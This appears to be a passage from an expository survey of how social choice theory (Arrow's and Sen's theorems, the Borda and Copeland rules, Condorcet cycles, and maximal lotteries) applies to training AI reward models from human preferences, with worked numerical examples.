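Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. Plurality, instant runoff and Borda always produce a ranking, so they have to break independence. For example, Borda puts B above C by 109 points to 103 in the 100 rankings, but if the developer removes A, C beats B by 51 to 49.

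Arrow's condition is strictly about changes in people's rankings, not about removing an option. But the same reversal happens if everybody moves A to the bottom without changing their order of B and C. C then has (2 × 51) + 49 = 151 points and B has (2 × 49) + 51 = 149.

The eight people who rank BAC cause the reversal. While A sits between B and C on their ballots, each of them gives B two points more than C. When A moves to the bottom, each gives B only one point more, so C gains eight points and overtakes B. A developer could decide whether B or C wins by including or leaving out A, even though A comes last in the Borda count.

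### Ways round the theorem

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, so a developer is free to give one up. Weakening the demand for a consistent ranking has limited benefits, though. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only society's strict preferences have to be consistent, and not its ties, any rule that meets the other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. Society adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can veto a strict preference that goes against their own. The oligarchy may include everyone, but then a single objection stops society from ranking one answer above another. The 100 people don't agree unanimously on any pair, so all three answers would tie.

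**Restricted preferences.** Cycles can't arise if people's preferences have enough structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line, each person has a favourite, and they like an option less the further it is from that favourite in either direction. Preferences about the length of an answer might work like this.

Suppose 101 people each have an ideal length for an answer, and they are ordered from the shortest ideal to the longest. The 51st person's ideal beats any longer answer, because that person and the 50 before them prefer it. It also beats any shorter answer, because that person and the 50 after them prefer it. Majority rule therefore has a clear winner.

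The basic-income rankings aren't single-peaked. Nobody with single-peaked preferences over three options puts the middle one last, but each of these answers is last for somebody (A for 52 people, B for 25 and C for 23). C still beats both the others, so single-peaked preferences aren't necessary to prevent a cycle, although they are enough to prevent one. The rankings in the three-person cycle aren't single-peaked either, and Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this by trying every order of the options.

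A developer can't require people to have preferences of this kind. Answers differ in stance, tone and evidence as well as length. Restricting the list to answers that differ only in length might avoid cycles, but then people couldn't express their disagreement about whether to take a position.

**Strength of preference.** Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions. If everyone rated the answers on a common scale, the developer could add up the ratings and satisfy independence, because the totals for B and C wouldn't depend on A. A common scale requires a way to compare one person's ratings with another's, which people's choices alone don't provide.

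Stretching everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10 brings back the original problem. One member of Dana's group would give A 9 points, C 2 and B 1. On the stretched scale, C gets 1.25. If the developer removes A, C becomes that person's favourite and its score rises to 10, although they still feel the same about it. Maskin also objects that anyone can check a ranking by offering the person a choice, but no similar test reveals how strongly they feel. People also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings, even when there are only two options.

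**Chance.** The developer could draw one of the 100 people at random and use that person's ranking. Each draw gives a consistent ranking, and the chance that B ranks above C is 49 per cent wherever people put A. Nobody is a dictator in advance, because anyone might be drawn. A would win 40 per cent of the time, B 34 and C 26. But if the developer drew again for each conversation, Dana could ask the same question twice and get different answers. An answer that one person ranked first and the other 99 ranked last would appear 1 per cent of the time. Maximal lotteries, another random method, set the odds using the head-to-head majorities.

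**Weaker independence.** Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is stricter than necessary. The condition is justified mainly because it prevents vote splitting, which plurality allows. Under plurality, if the 26 people who rank CBA moved C to the bottom, B would have 60 first choices and beat A, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. But independence also stops a rule from considering the options that people place between two others, which can be evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the two to the other.

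Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes options A, B and C. Maskin shows that the expected gap between a person's utilities for B and C is larger when the person ranks A between them than when they don't. This is because the gap between a person's best and worst options is larger than the gap between either of them and the middle one.

His modified condition therefore requires the group's ranking of two options to stay the same only if each person ranks the two in the same order as before and has the same number of other options between them. Plurality still fails, because the 26 people who move C from top to bottom don't have it between A and B before or after the change, yet the group's ranking of A and B reverses. Borda passes. It reversed B and C only because eight people moved A out from between them.

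Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition and several others. The rule must work for all strict rankings, satisfy versions of May's anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, and be continuous, which rules out certain abrupt changes in the outcome. It must also satisfy ranking consistency, which means that if separate parts of the population each produce the same strict group ranking, the top option in that ranking must win in the whole population. The proof assumes an infinite continuum of voters, none of whom is indifferent between options. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the theorem to finite groups by adding an axiom that the outcome shouldn't be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

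This is a serious case for Borda, but it depends on the extra conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies other rules that satisfy the relaxed form of independence. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, combine a different relaxation, which they call Coherent IIA, with five widely accepted axioms and arrive at a rule that agrees with pairwise majority whenever there is no cycle. That rule would choose C from the 100 rankings, where Borda chooses B. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda respects unanimous preferences but doesn't always respect pairwise majorities.

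Maskin's argument about strength of preference also assumes that the observer can't tell the options apart beforehand. This is reasonable for someone designing a rule for unknown future elections, but less so for a developer who wrote the three answers. The eight people who put A between B and C may hardly care which answer they get.

### Sen's liberal paradox

None of Arrow's conditions protects people's control over their private lives. In 1970 Sen showed that even a small protection of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences. His result assumes only that the procedure accepts any set of preferences, respects unanimity, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. It doesn't need Arrow's independence condition or a complete group ranking.

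Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Prude would rather not read the book, and that is his own business, so nobody reading it should rank above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so by the same reasoning Lewd reading it should rank above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes therefore ranks below another, so none can be chosen as best.

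The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. One response is to give less weight to such meddlesome preferences, even when they make a choice unanimous. This means giving up weak Pareto, which Sen argued can be too strong a condition.

### Mishra's argument that universal alignment is impossible

Mishra (2023) applies both theorems to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI systems democratically while treating annotators equally. He also argues, using Sen's theorem, that a democratically trained model can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and that universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models aligned with the preferences of particular user groups.

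The four rules produce three different winners, which is enough to justify the first recommendation. Mishra's theoretical conclusions are too strong. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent a rule from treating people equally, since all four rules do so. Sen's theorem shows that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, not that all do. If Dana and Eli each care only about how their own assistant talks to them, both can have what they want.

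Sen's theorem is correct, but Mishra's own example doesn't produce the conflict it describes. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and a neutral one. The first prefers the neutral statement, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The second prefers "not fascist", then the neutral statement, then "fascist". The rights that Mishra gives the second annotator put "not fascist" above neutral and neutral above "fascist". The annotators agree only that neutral is better than "fascist", which is consistent with this order.

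Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people choosing among at least three options, so aligning a model with a narrower group does not avoid it either. Narrowing the group helps only if the members' preferences are similar enough, as in Black's single-peaked case.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) cite Mishra's paper but don't answer it point by point. They argue that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to RLHF, because elections and RLHF differ in several ways.

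| | Standard election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | An unlimited range of prompts and answers, of which people see a sample |
| People | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Evaluators who may not represent the population and who each compare a few pairs |
| Result | One winner or several | A score for any possible answer, including new ones |
| How to judge it | Axioms, or the welfare lost by choosing the wrong winner | How well the scores apply to new prompts and answers |

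Some voting conditions carry over to reward models with changes. In Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, if everyone in the population scores one answer higher than another by more than a set margin, the reward model must do so too, even for people and answers missing from the training data. Other conditions, such as the requirement that an option must win if a majority ranks it first, have no clear equivalent.

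The paper's version of Condorcet consistency changes the original idea more than the paper acknowledges, because it compares average scores instead of counting how many people prefer each answer. If two people prefer one answer by 1 point each and a third prefers the alternative by 5, the alternative has the higher average even though the majority prefers the first answer. Comparing averages also assumes that everyone's scores are on a common scale.

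Arrow's problem remains despite these differences. If annotators ranked every answer on a finite list, a reward model would turn their rankings into scores. Scores always produce a consistent ranking, so the method would have to break one of Arrow's other conditions. Missing comparisons and unseen answers only make the task harder.

But Dai and Fleisig rightly call it naive to infer from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because the conditions worth insisting on depend on the decision. They also distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must affect all users. Dana can have a blunter assistant than Eli, so the developer needn't combine their preferences about tone, but it does have to settle on one policy for matters where one user's assistant can harm other people. Universal alignment, in the sense of satisfying everyone's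 every preference, is impossible simply because people disagree. A developer can still choose a defensible rule for the decisions that everyone has to share.

### How often majorities form cycles

Cycles matter to RLHF because a reward model gives each response a single number. To match the majority preferences in a Condorcet cycle, it would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle.

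*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit preferences that form a cycle. If two-thirds of choices favour A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A, the model implies a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, for each pair. The three gaps would add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle starts and ends at A's score, so no set of scores can fit all three percentages.

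How often this happens depends on people's preferences. A common starting assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, is that each person is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of everyone else. With three people and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, of which 12, or 5.6 per cent, form a cycle. As the number of people grows without limit, the figure rises only to about 8.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation that treated every possible mix of the six rankings as equally likely, and found that about 6 per cent of the mixes were cyclic.

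Adding more responses has a much larger effect. Under impartial culture, a developer can divide 30 responses into ten separate sets of three, each with an independent 5.6 per cent chance of a cycle among three annotators. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. With 300 responses it is above 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove a general bound for three or more annotators:

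P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

Here n is the number of responses, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of responses has to grow for the result to apply, though Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

Liu and colleagues extend the bound beyond impartial culture to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A person picks each response as their first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks their second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, a person prefers the first to the second with probability 3/5, the second to the third with probability 2/3, and the first to the third with probability 3/4.

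Adding annotators makes cycles rarer in this example. The chance of a cycle is 1 in 30 with three annotators, but with thousands, the majorities will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which can't form a cycle. The same is true of any fixed list of responses with unequal weights. So consulting more people can remove cycles caused by chance in a small sample, but not those that reflect a real pattern of disagreement in the population.

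The extended bound also assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits as the list grows. If the largest weight is nine times the smallest, for example, every response must have at least a 10 per cent chance of being preferred to any other. This is plausible for competent answers that differ in style or emphasis, but not for a list that includes gibberish, which almost nobody would prefer to a competent answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RLHF will almost always run into cycles in practice.

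A cycle may also be harmless if it involves only responses that the developer wouldn't use. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them. But under their assumptions, such a winner becomes less likely as the list of responses grows. With three annotators, making the list four times as long roughly halves the chance of a winner, and the chance falls faster with more annotators.

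Dong and colleagues looked for related inconsistencies in Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, datasets of people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. They varied how finely a reward model could distinguish responses. A coarse model treats different responses as the same, so it loses information about what people prefer. A finer model recovers that information but exposes more comparisons that no single set of scores can fit. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These results suggest that inconsistent group preferences affect real data, but they don't establish how often the best available answers form a cycle.

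## The voting rule built into reward-model training

A developer who trains a reward model on a Condorcet cycle will still get scores, even though no set of scores can fit the cycle. The same is true for any group whose comparisons don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, including the 100 people in the example. The scores will inevitably get some of the group's comparisons wrong. Under simple conditions, they rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does.

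### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a simplified case. They assume that the developer has asked enough people to know what percentage prefer each answer to each other answer, and that every pair came up equally often. They also assume that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the others.

Training looks for scores at which no small change would reduce the average penalty. Take the comparison between B and A. Let s be the share of people who prefer B, and p the share that the model predicts from the current scores. If B's score rises slightly, the penalty for each choice of B falls at a rate of 1 − p, and the penalty for each choice of A rises at a rate of p. The average penalty on this comparison therefore changes at the rate

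(1 − s)p − s(1 − p) = p − s

which is the model's error. B's score affects two comparisons, one with A and one with C, so at the best fit those two errors must add up to zero. In other words, B's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. The actual total is 0.60 + 0.49 = 1.09, which is B's Borda count of 109 divided by the 100 people. The same reasoning applies to A and C.

It remains to show that an answer with a higher total also gets a higher score. Imagine comparing each answer with itself as well, with half the votes going each way. The model also predicts one half, so the totals still match. Every answer now faces the same three opponents. Writing σ(x) for exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)), an answer with score t has the predicted total

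f(t) = σ(t − r(A)) + σ(t − r(B)) + σ(t − r(C))

Each term grows as t grows, so f(t) does too. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa.

For the 100 people, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for B, 0.04 for C and −0.16 for A. Only the differences between the scores matter, so they are set to average zero.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
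|---|---|---|
| B with A | 60% | 57% |
| C with A | 52% | 55% |
| B with C | 49% | 52% |

The model is wrong by about 3 points on every pair, and it predicts the wrong majority on the last pair. More data wouldn't help. Taken separately, the percentages imply that B leads A by 0.41, B trails C by 0.04, and C leads A by 0.08. But the last two gaps together imply that B leads A by only 0.04. The best fit spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs while keeping each answer's total right.

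The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper, and note that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. All three assumed that the formula actually generated the comparisons. Anderson and co-authors stated the result in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

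This result depends on the assumption of equal sampling. In the general version of the theorem, an answer's score depends on how often people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from those the developer shows them. B leads because it beats A 60–40, so it keeps its lead only if A is shown often enough. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently, and A makes up less than one-ninth of the draws, C gets the highest score instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

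Even with equal sampling, a reward model can score another option above the one most people rank first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would score red highest even though three of the five people rank blue first.

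Critics of the Borda count say that it favors bland answers that many people find acceptable over distinctive ones that people love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts for this reason that RLHF will produce models that feel like a "safe average", even if nobody set out to make them cautious. This is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't hold for every set of rankings. Among the 100 people, C is a more typical compromise than B, because 51 people rank C second and 23 rank it last, compared with 41 and 25 for B. The Borda count still picks B, because B has more first choices.

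### Hidden context

The theorem applies even if the disagreement doesn't come from different people. Siththaranjan and co-authors use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't among the reward model's inputs. In ordinary RLHF, the annotator's identity is hidden context because the inputs are only the prompt and the answers. The time of day is also hidden context if Dana chooses differently when she is tired. A dataset can also mix comparisons made for different purposes. In one that Anthropic published, some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A single reward model trained on all of it has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and its inputs don't include the instruction behind each label.

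The Borda count combines preferences across contexts hidden from the model, weighting each context by how often it occurs. If Dana prefers A to C in 70 per cent of her morning comparisons and 40 per cent of her afternoon ones, and she does equal numbers of each, the model learns from an average of 55 per cent, which may not match her preferences at any time of day.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose the other information is worth 1 point to each of 80 richer students, and the grant information is worth 10 points to each of 20 poorer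 ones. The grant information has the higher total value, 200 points against 80, but it loses the comparison 80 to 20.

If the company had collected ratings instead, an ordinary least-squares regression would have estimated the average value of each kind of information, even without knowing anyone's income. The grant would then have scored higher, averaging 2 points against 0.8. But this works only if the students' ratings are on a common scale, which is hard to establish.

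To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the comparisons. When they trained such a model on Anthropic's mixed dataset, it picked out cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, without being told which labels were for which goal. When they had the model score wide-range answers more cautiously, it much less often preferred answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The method flags disagreements, but the developer still has to decide what to do about them.

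### How preparing the data changes the rule

Developers often simplify their data before training. If several people have judged the same pair, a developer may keep only the majority's choice and discard the minority's as noise. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems are trained this way, and point out that it changes the voting rule.

For the 100 people, the three majority labels are C over A, C over B, and B over A. The reward model now learns from data in which C wins both of its contests, B wins one, and A wins none. The Copeland rule ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, and it puts C first. Dana gets her second choice instead of her last, although nobody's ranking has changed.

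The rule treats C's 51–49 win over B the same as a unanimous one. If two of the people who prefer C to B changed their minds, the label would flip and B would win. Under the original data, B wins whether or not they change their minds.

Majority labels can also leave training without a best fit. When every label says that C beats B, widening the gap between their scores always reduces the penalty, so the scores can grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single solution without changing the ranking. The size of the gaps then depends on this added penalty and no longer on how divided people were.

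Another common kind of dataset has only one person's label for each pair. Dong and colleagues report that Xiao and co-authors (2025) proved that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities and chooses the Condorcet winner. This differs from the Borda result, in which the model chooses B although a majority prefers C, probably because the two results describe different data. With one label per pair, the majority on each pair is the one person who judged it. Each answer's win count is then the number of pairs it won, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same result. If the labels contain no cycle, ranking the answers by score agrees with every label.

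On this reading, a model can match every majority in its dataset and still go against the majority of the population. Suppose that for each of the three pairs, the developer picks one of the 100 people at random to label it. B then wins both its comparisons 29 per cent of the time, C does so 27 per cent of the time and A 19 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent of cases the labels form a cycle, even though the majority preferences of the 100 people don't.

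Real training probably falls between the two cases. Even if each pair gets only one label, a reward model gives similar answers similar scores, so labels from many people on many similar pairs can act like percentages on one pair, which makes the Borda result relevant again.

### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, C′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of C. Everyone ranks C′ just below C and keeps the other answers in the same order.

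| Answer | Borda count before | Borda count after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 136 |
| B | 109 | 158 |
| C | 103 | 203 |
| C′ | – | 103 |

C overtakes B without gaining any support against A or B. It gets 100 extra points for beating its own paraphrase, C′, while B gets 49 from its comparison with C′. The new scores are roughly 0.56 for C, 0.08 for B, −0.15 for A and −0.50 for C′. The model now predicts that 62 per cent of people prefer C to B, but the actual figure is 51 per cent. The scores of C and C′ also differ by more than 1, a larger gap than between any two of the original answers, although C and C′ have the same content.

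The effect is so large because everyone agrees that the paraphrase is worse than C. If people were instead evenly split between C and each paraphrase, and between any two paraphrases, the developer would need to add seven paraphrases for C to overtake B, by 453 points to 452.

Near-identical candidates are rare in elections, but a language model can easily write eight versions of one answer. When a developer samples answers for people to compare, the number of versions of each idea depends mostly on what the model tends to write. The developer can automatically remove exact copies, but not answers that say much the same thing in a different order or at a different length.

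Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), who also co-wrote the survey. It is meant to ensure that adding a near-duplicate answer barely changes the existing scores, and that the duplicate scores almost the same as the original. The developer turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places similar answers close together in a space. An answer's weight is the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, so answers in a crowded area count for less.

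This correction depends on which answers the developer treats as similar. The developer has to choose the embedding, the distance measure, and the region of possible answers over which to calculate the weights. If the embedding places a long version of C far from a short one, the two count as separate answers. In Anthropic's constitution experiment, the organisers faced the same question when they decided by hand which public statements to merge.

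The proof also assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that two very similar answers do about equally well against any third answer and split the vote when compared with each other. The clumsy paraphrase breaks this assumption, because everyone prefers C to it however similar they are. Suppose A and B each have a weight of one-third, and C and C′ share the remaining third. The weighted version of the Borda count is the chance of beating an opponent drawn according to these weights, with a draw against itself counting as half a win:

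| Answer | Before C′ | After C′, if people split evenly between C and C′ | After C′, if everyone prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| B | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| C | 51% | 51% | 59% |

The weights protect A and B in both cases. But when everyone prefers C to C′, C still gains from beating its own paraphrase and still overtakes B. The correction therefore works when people regard the duplicates as interchangeable, but not when they consider one slightly worse.

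### When the model overrules everyone

An unrestricted reward model trained on every pair equally often never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the first does at least as well as the second against every other answer and also wins their direct contest, so it has the higher Borda count. But an unrestricted model can't score an answer that nobody has compared. Real reward models calculate every score from the same limited set of parameters, which lets them score new answers but means training can't adjust one score without changing others.

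*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that such a model can give a higher score to the answer that everyone ranked lower. The paper studies linear reward models, which score an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a simpler example that shows what goes wrong, using only one person and three answers. In the version below, the two features are how much evidence an answer contains and how clearly it is written, both measured relative to answer Q.

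| Answer | Evidence | Clarity | Person's own score | Best-fitting model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person cares twice as much about clarity as about evidence, so their score is half the evidence plus the clarity. They rank P first, R second and Q third. The squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, and the best fit gives evidence a weight of about 1.00 and clarity about 0.06. The model therefore ranks Q above R, contrary to the person's ranking.

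The model had the right features, and other weights within the limit would have ranked all three answers correctly, but they would have fitted the data worse. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which has far more evidence than the others, so a large weight on evidence makes the predictions for both more confident and greatly reduces their penalties. Q and R are so similar that the prediction for them stays close to 50 per cent whatever the weights are, so getting that pair right reduces the total penalty only slightly. The total is 1.34 for the best fit and at least 1.49 for any weights that give the correct ranking.

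With one person and no limit on the weights, training could keep increasing them until all three comparisons came out right. In a group, disagreement limits how far the weights grow. If 60 people prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, widening the gap between the scores reduces 60 penalties and increases 40, so past some point it raises the total penalty. The original proof uses this effect. It has two camps with opposing tastes and six answers, three of which are originals and three close copies of them. The camps agree on only one pair, where both prefer a copy to its original, and the best-fitting model ranks that pair the wrong way round. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it preserves the result.

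Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem. The earlier paper also proves that any rule that produces linear scores using only the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes violate a unanimous preference. The Copeland rule always respects unanimous preferences when it can produce any ranking, but a linear model can't produce every ranking.

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitably limited parameters. Three voters are enough in each case. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. But their theorems rely on preferences constructed after the model's size is fixed, so they don't establish how often such preferences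 would arise for a large reward model. A richer model also has a drawback, since Dong and colleagues found that it exposes more comparisons that no scores can fit. They also prove that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best compromise.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are principles than when they are a large group of people, who almost never agree completely. If a developer trains a model to follow three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer can easily be better than another on all three. A reward model that ranks them the other way round would favor the answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

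### Remedies and measurements

The first remedy, which came with the original proof, fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the answers that a linear model can put there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. This guarantees that the ranking respects every unanimous preference, and that it follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can. But the method assumes that a linear model could reproduce each person's ranking, which a developer can't check without collecting complete rankings. If no linear model can respect all the unanimous preferences, the method returns no ranking.

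Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. In the example with P, Q and R, the comparisons with a large difference in evidence dominated the result. If the differences in features between compared options all have the same length and are spread evenly over every direction, a linear model trained in the usual way respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs missing from the data. It can still go against majorities. A developer can rescale the differences to the same length, but covering all directions may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. The proof also assumes a continuous, perfectly even spread of directions, which no finite dataset has.

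Some preferences don't fit any linear model, so Nasipuri and co-authors let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula by its own adjustment. They look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. This total measures how far the group's preferences are from anything a linear model can express. New answers have no adjustments, though, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

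They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial they drew 500 of the 2,710 groups at random and fitted one linear model to all 500.

| Preferences that the linear model reversed | Standard Bradley–Terry training | Second version of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
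| Majority, but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Standard training occasionally overruled real groups that agreed completely. These rates also imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, so complete agreement isn't rare in groups of five. The much higher figure for majorities is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. Some of those reversals may come from the Borda count, which doesn't always follow majorities, and others from the limits of a linear model.

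The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured it on the same preferences they had used to fit the models. It shows that a linear model can match these groups much better than standard training does, but not whether it would also do better on new statements. This matters because a developer needs a reward model mainly for new answers.

### How optimisation enlarges small gaps

The scores for the three basic-income answers are close, within 0.28 of each other, because the group has no strong collective preference. But the final training step can still favour one answer heavily, as it did with the 60–40 split described earlier.

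In the idealised version of this step, the new model produces each answer y with probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(β × r(y))

The number β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, the result is as follows, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
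|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 37% | 34% |
| 10 | 4% | 66% | 30% |
| 50 | Below 1% | 98% | 2% |

Forty of the 100 people rank A first, but the assistant rarely answers A at β = 10 and almost never does at β = 50. Researchers call this preference collapse, meaning that the trained model concentrates on one answer far more than people's preferences do.

Strong optimisation also magnifies any mistake in the scores. The Borda count gives B a score 0.08 higher than C's, even though 51 of the 100 people prefer C. At β = 50, that small lead makes the assistant give B about 55 times as often as C. If the developer had used majority labels, C would have had the lead, possibly a larger one.

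How common each answer ends up also depends on how common it was in the original model, because the reward determines only how much more or less common it becomes. If the original model had given A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, then at β = 10 A would still be the most common answer, at about 43 per cent, despite having the lowest score. So a developer can't tell which answer people preferred just by counting the assistant's answers after training.

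These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Concentrating on one answer can also be desirable if the question has a correct answer and people's comparisons favour it.

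## Alternative aggregation rules for AI training

A reward model scores every answer on one scale, so it has to break any Condorcet cycle somewhere, and strong optimisation can then make the AI almost always give an answer that scored only slightly higher than another. Researchers have proposed alternative rules, some of which follow majorities more closely than the Borda count does, while others are meant to raise total welfare, preserve disagreement or protect the people who would lose most.

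### Maximal lotteries

A lottery assigns each answer a probability of being chosen. One lottery beats another if, when an answer is drawn from each, the majority margin is positive on average. This margin is the share of people who prefer the first lottery's answer minus the share who prefer the second's. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. Kreweras described the idea in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in 1984.

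Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.2 (60 per cent to 40), B beats C by 0.4 (70 to 30), and C beats A by 0.6 (80 to 20). If a, b and c are the chances of choosing each answer, the lottery must at least break even against all three:

- Against A: 0.6c − 0.2b ≥ 0, so b is at most 3c.
- Against B: 0.2a − 0.4c ≥ 0, so a is at least 2c.
- Against C: 0.4b − 0.6a ≥ 0, so b is at least 1.5a.

Together these conditions force b to equal 3c and a to equal 2c. Since the chances add up to 1, the lottery gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. (These margins are possible only if different people judge different pairs. In one group with consistent rankings, the margins around a cycle can't add up to more than 1. Halving all three would meet that limit and leave the lottery unchanged.)

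Each answer's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C has the smallest chance even though it has the largest win. C is included only because it beats A, and it wins by so much that a small chance is enough. Using the same comparisons, the Borda count ties B and C at 110 points per 100 people and puts A last with 80.

For the 100 people in the main example, the maximal lottery chooses C with certainty. C beats both other answers, so any lottery that sometimes chose A or B would lose to it. Dana gets her second choice every time, and the 40 people who rank A first never get A. A maximal lottery mixes answers only when there is a cycle or a tie, so it doesn't divide the answers among camps in proportion to their size. Like the Copeland rule, it would switch from C to B if two of the people who prefer C to B changed their minds.

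Removing an answer that the lottery never chooses has no effect, because the same lottery still breaks even against every remaining answer. The clumsy paraphrase C′, which changed the Borda winner, therefore makes no difference here. Exact copies are also harmless, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose the developer adds a trivial rewording of C that beats C by 51 to 49 and loses to B by 51 to 49. C still beats B by 51 to 49, so the three form a cycle with equal margins and the lottery gives each a 1/3 chance, raising B's chance from zero.

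### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write too many different answers for a developer to list them all and solve for the lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the lottery through training. The developer fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates how many people would prefer the first. Because this model compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, it can represent a cycle.

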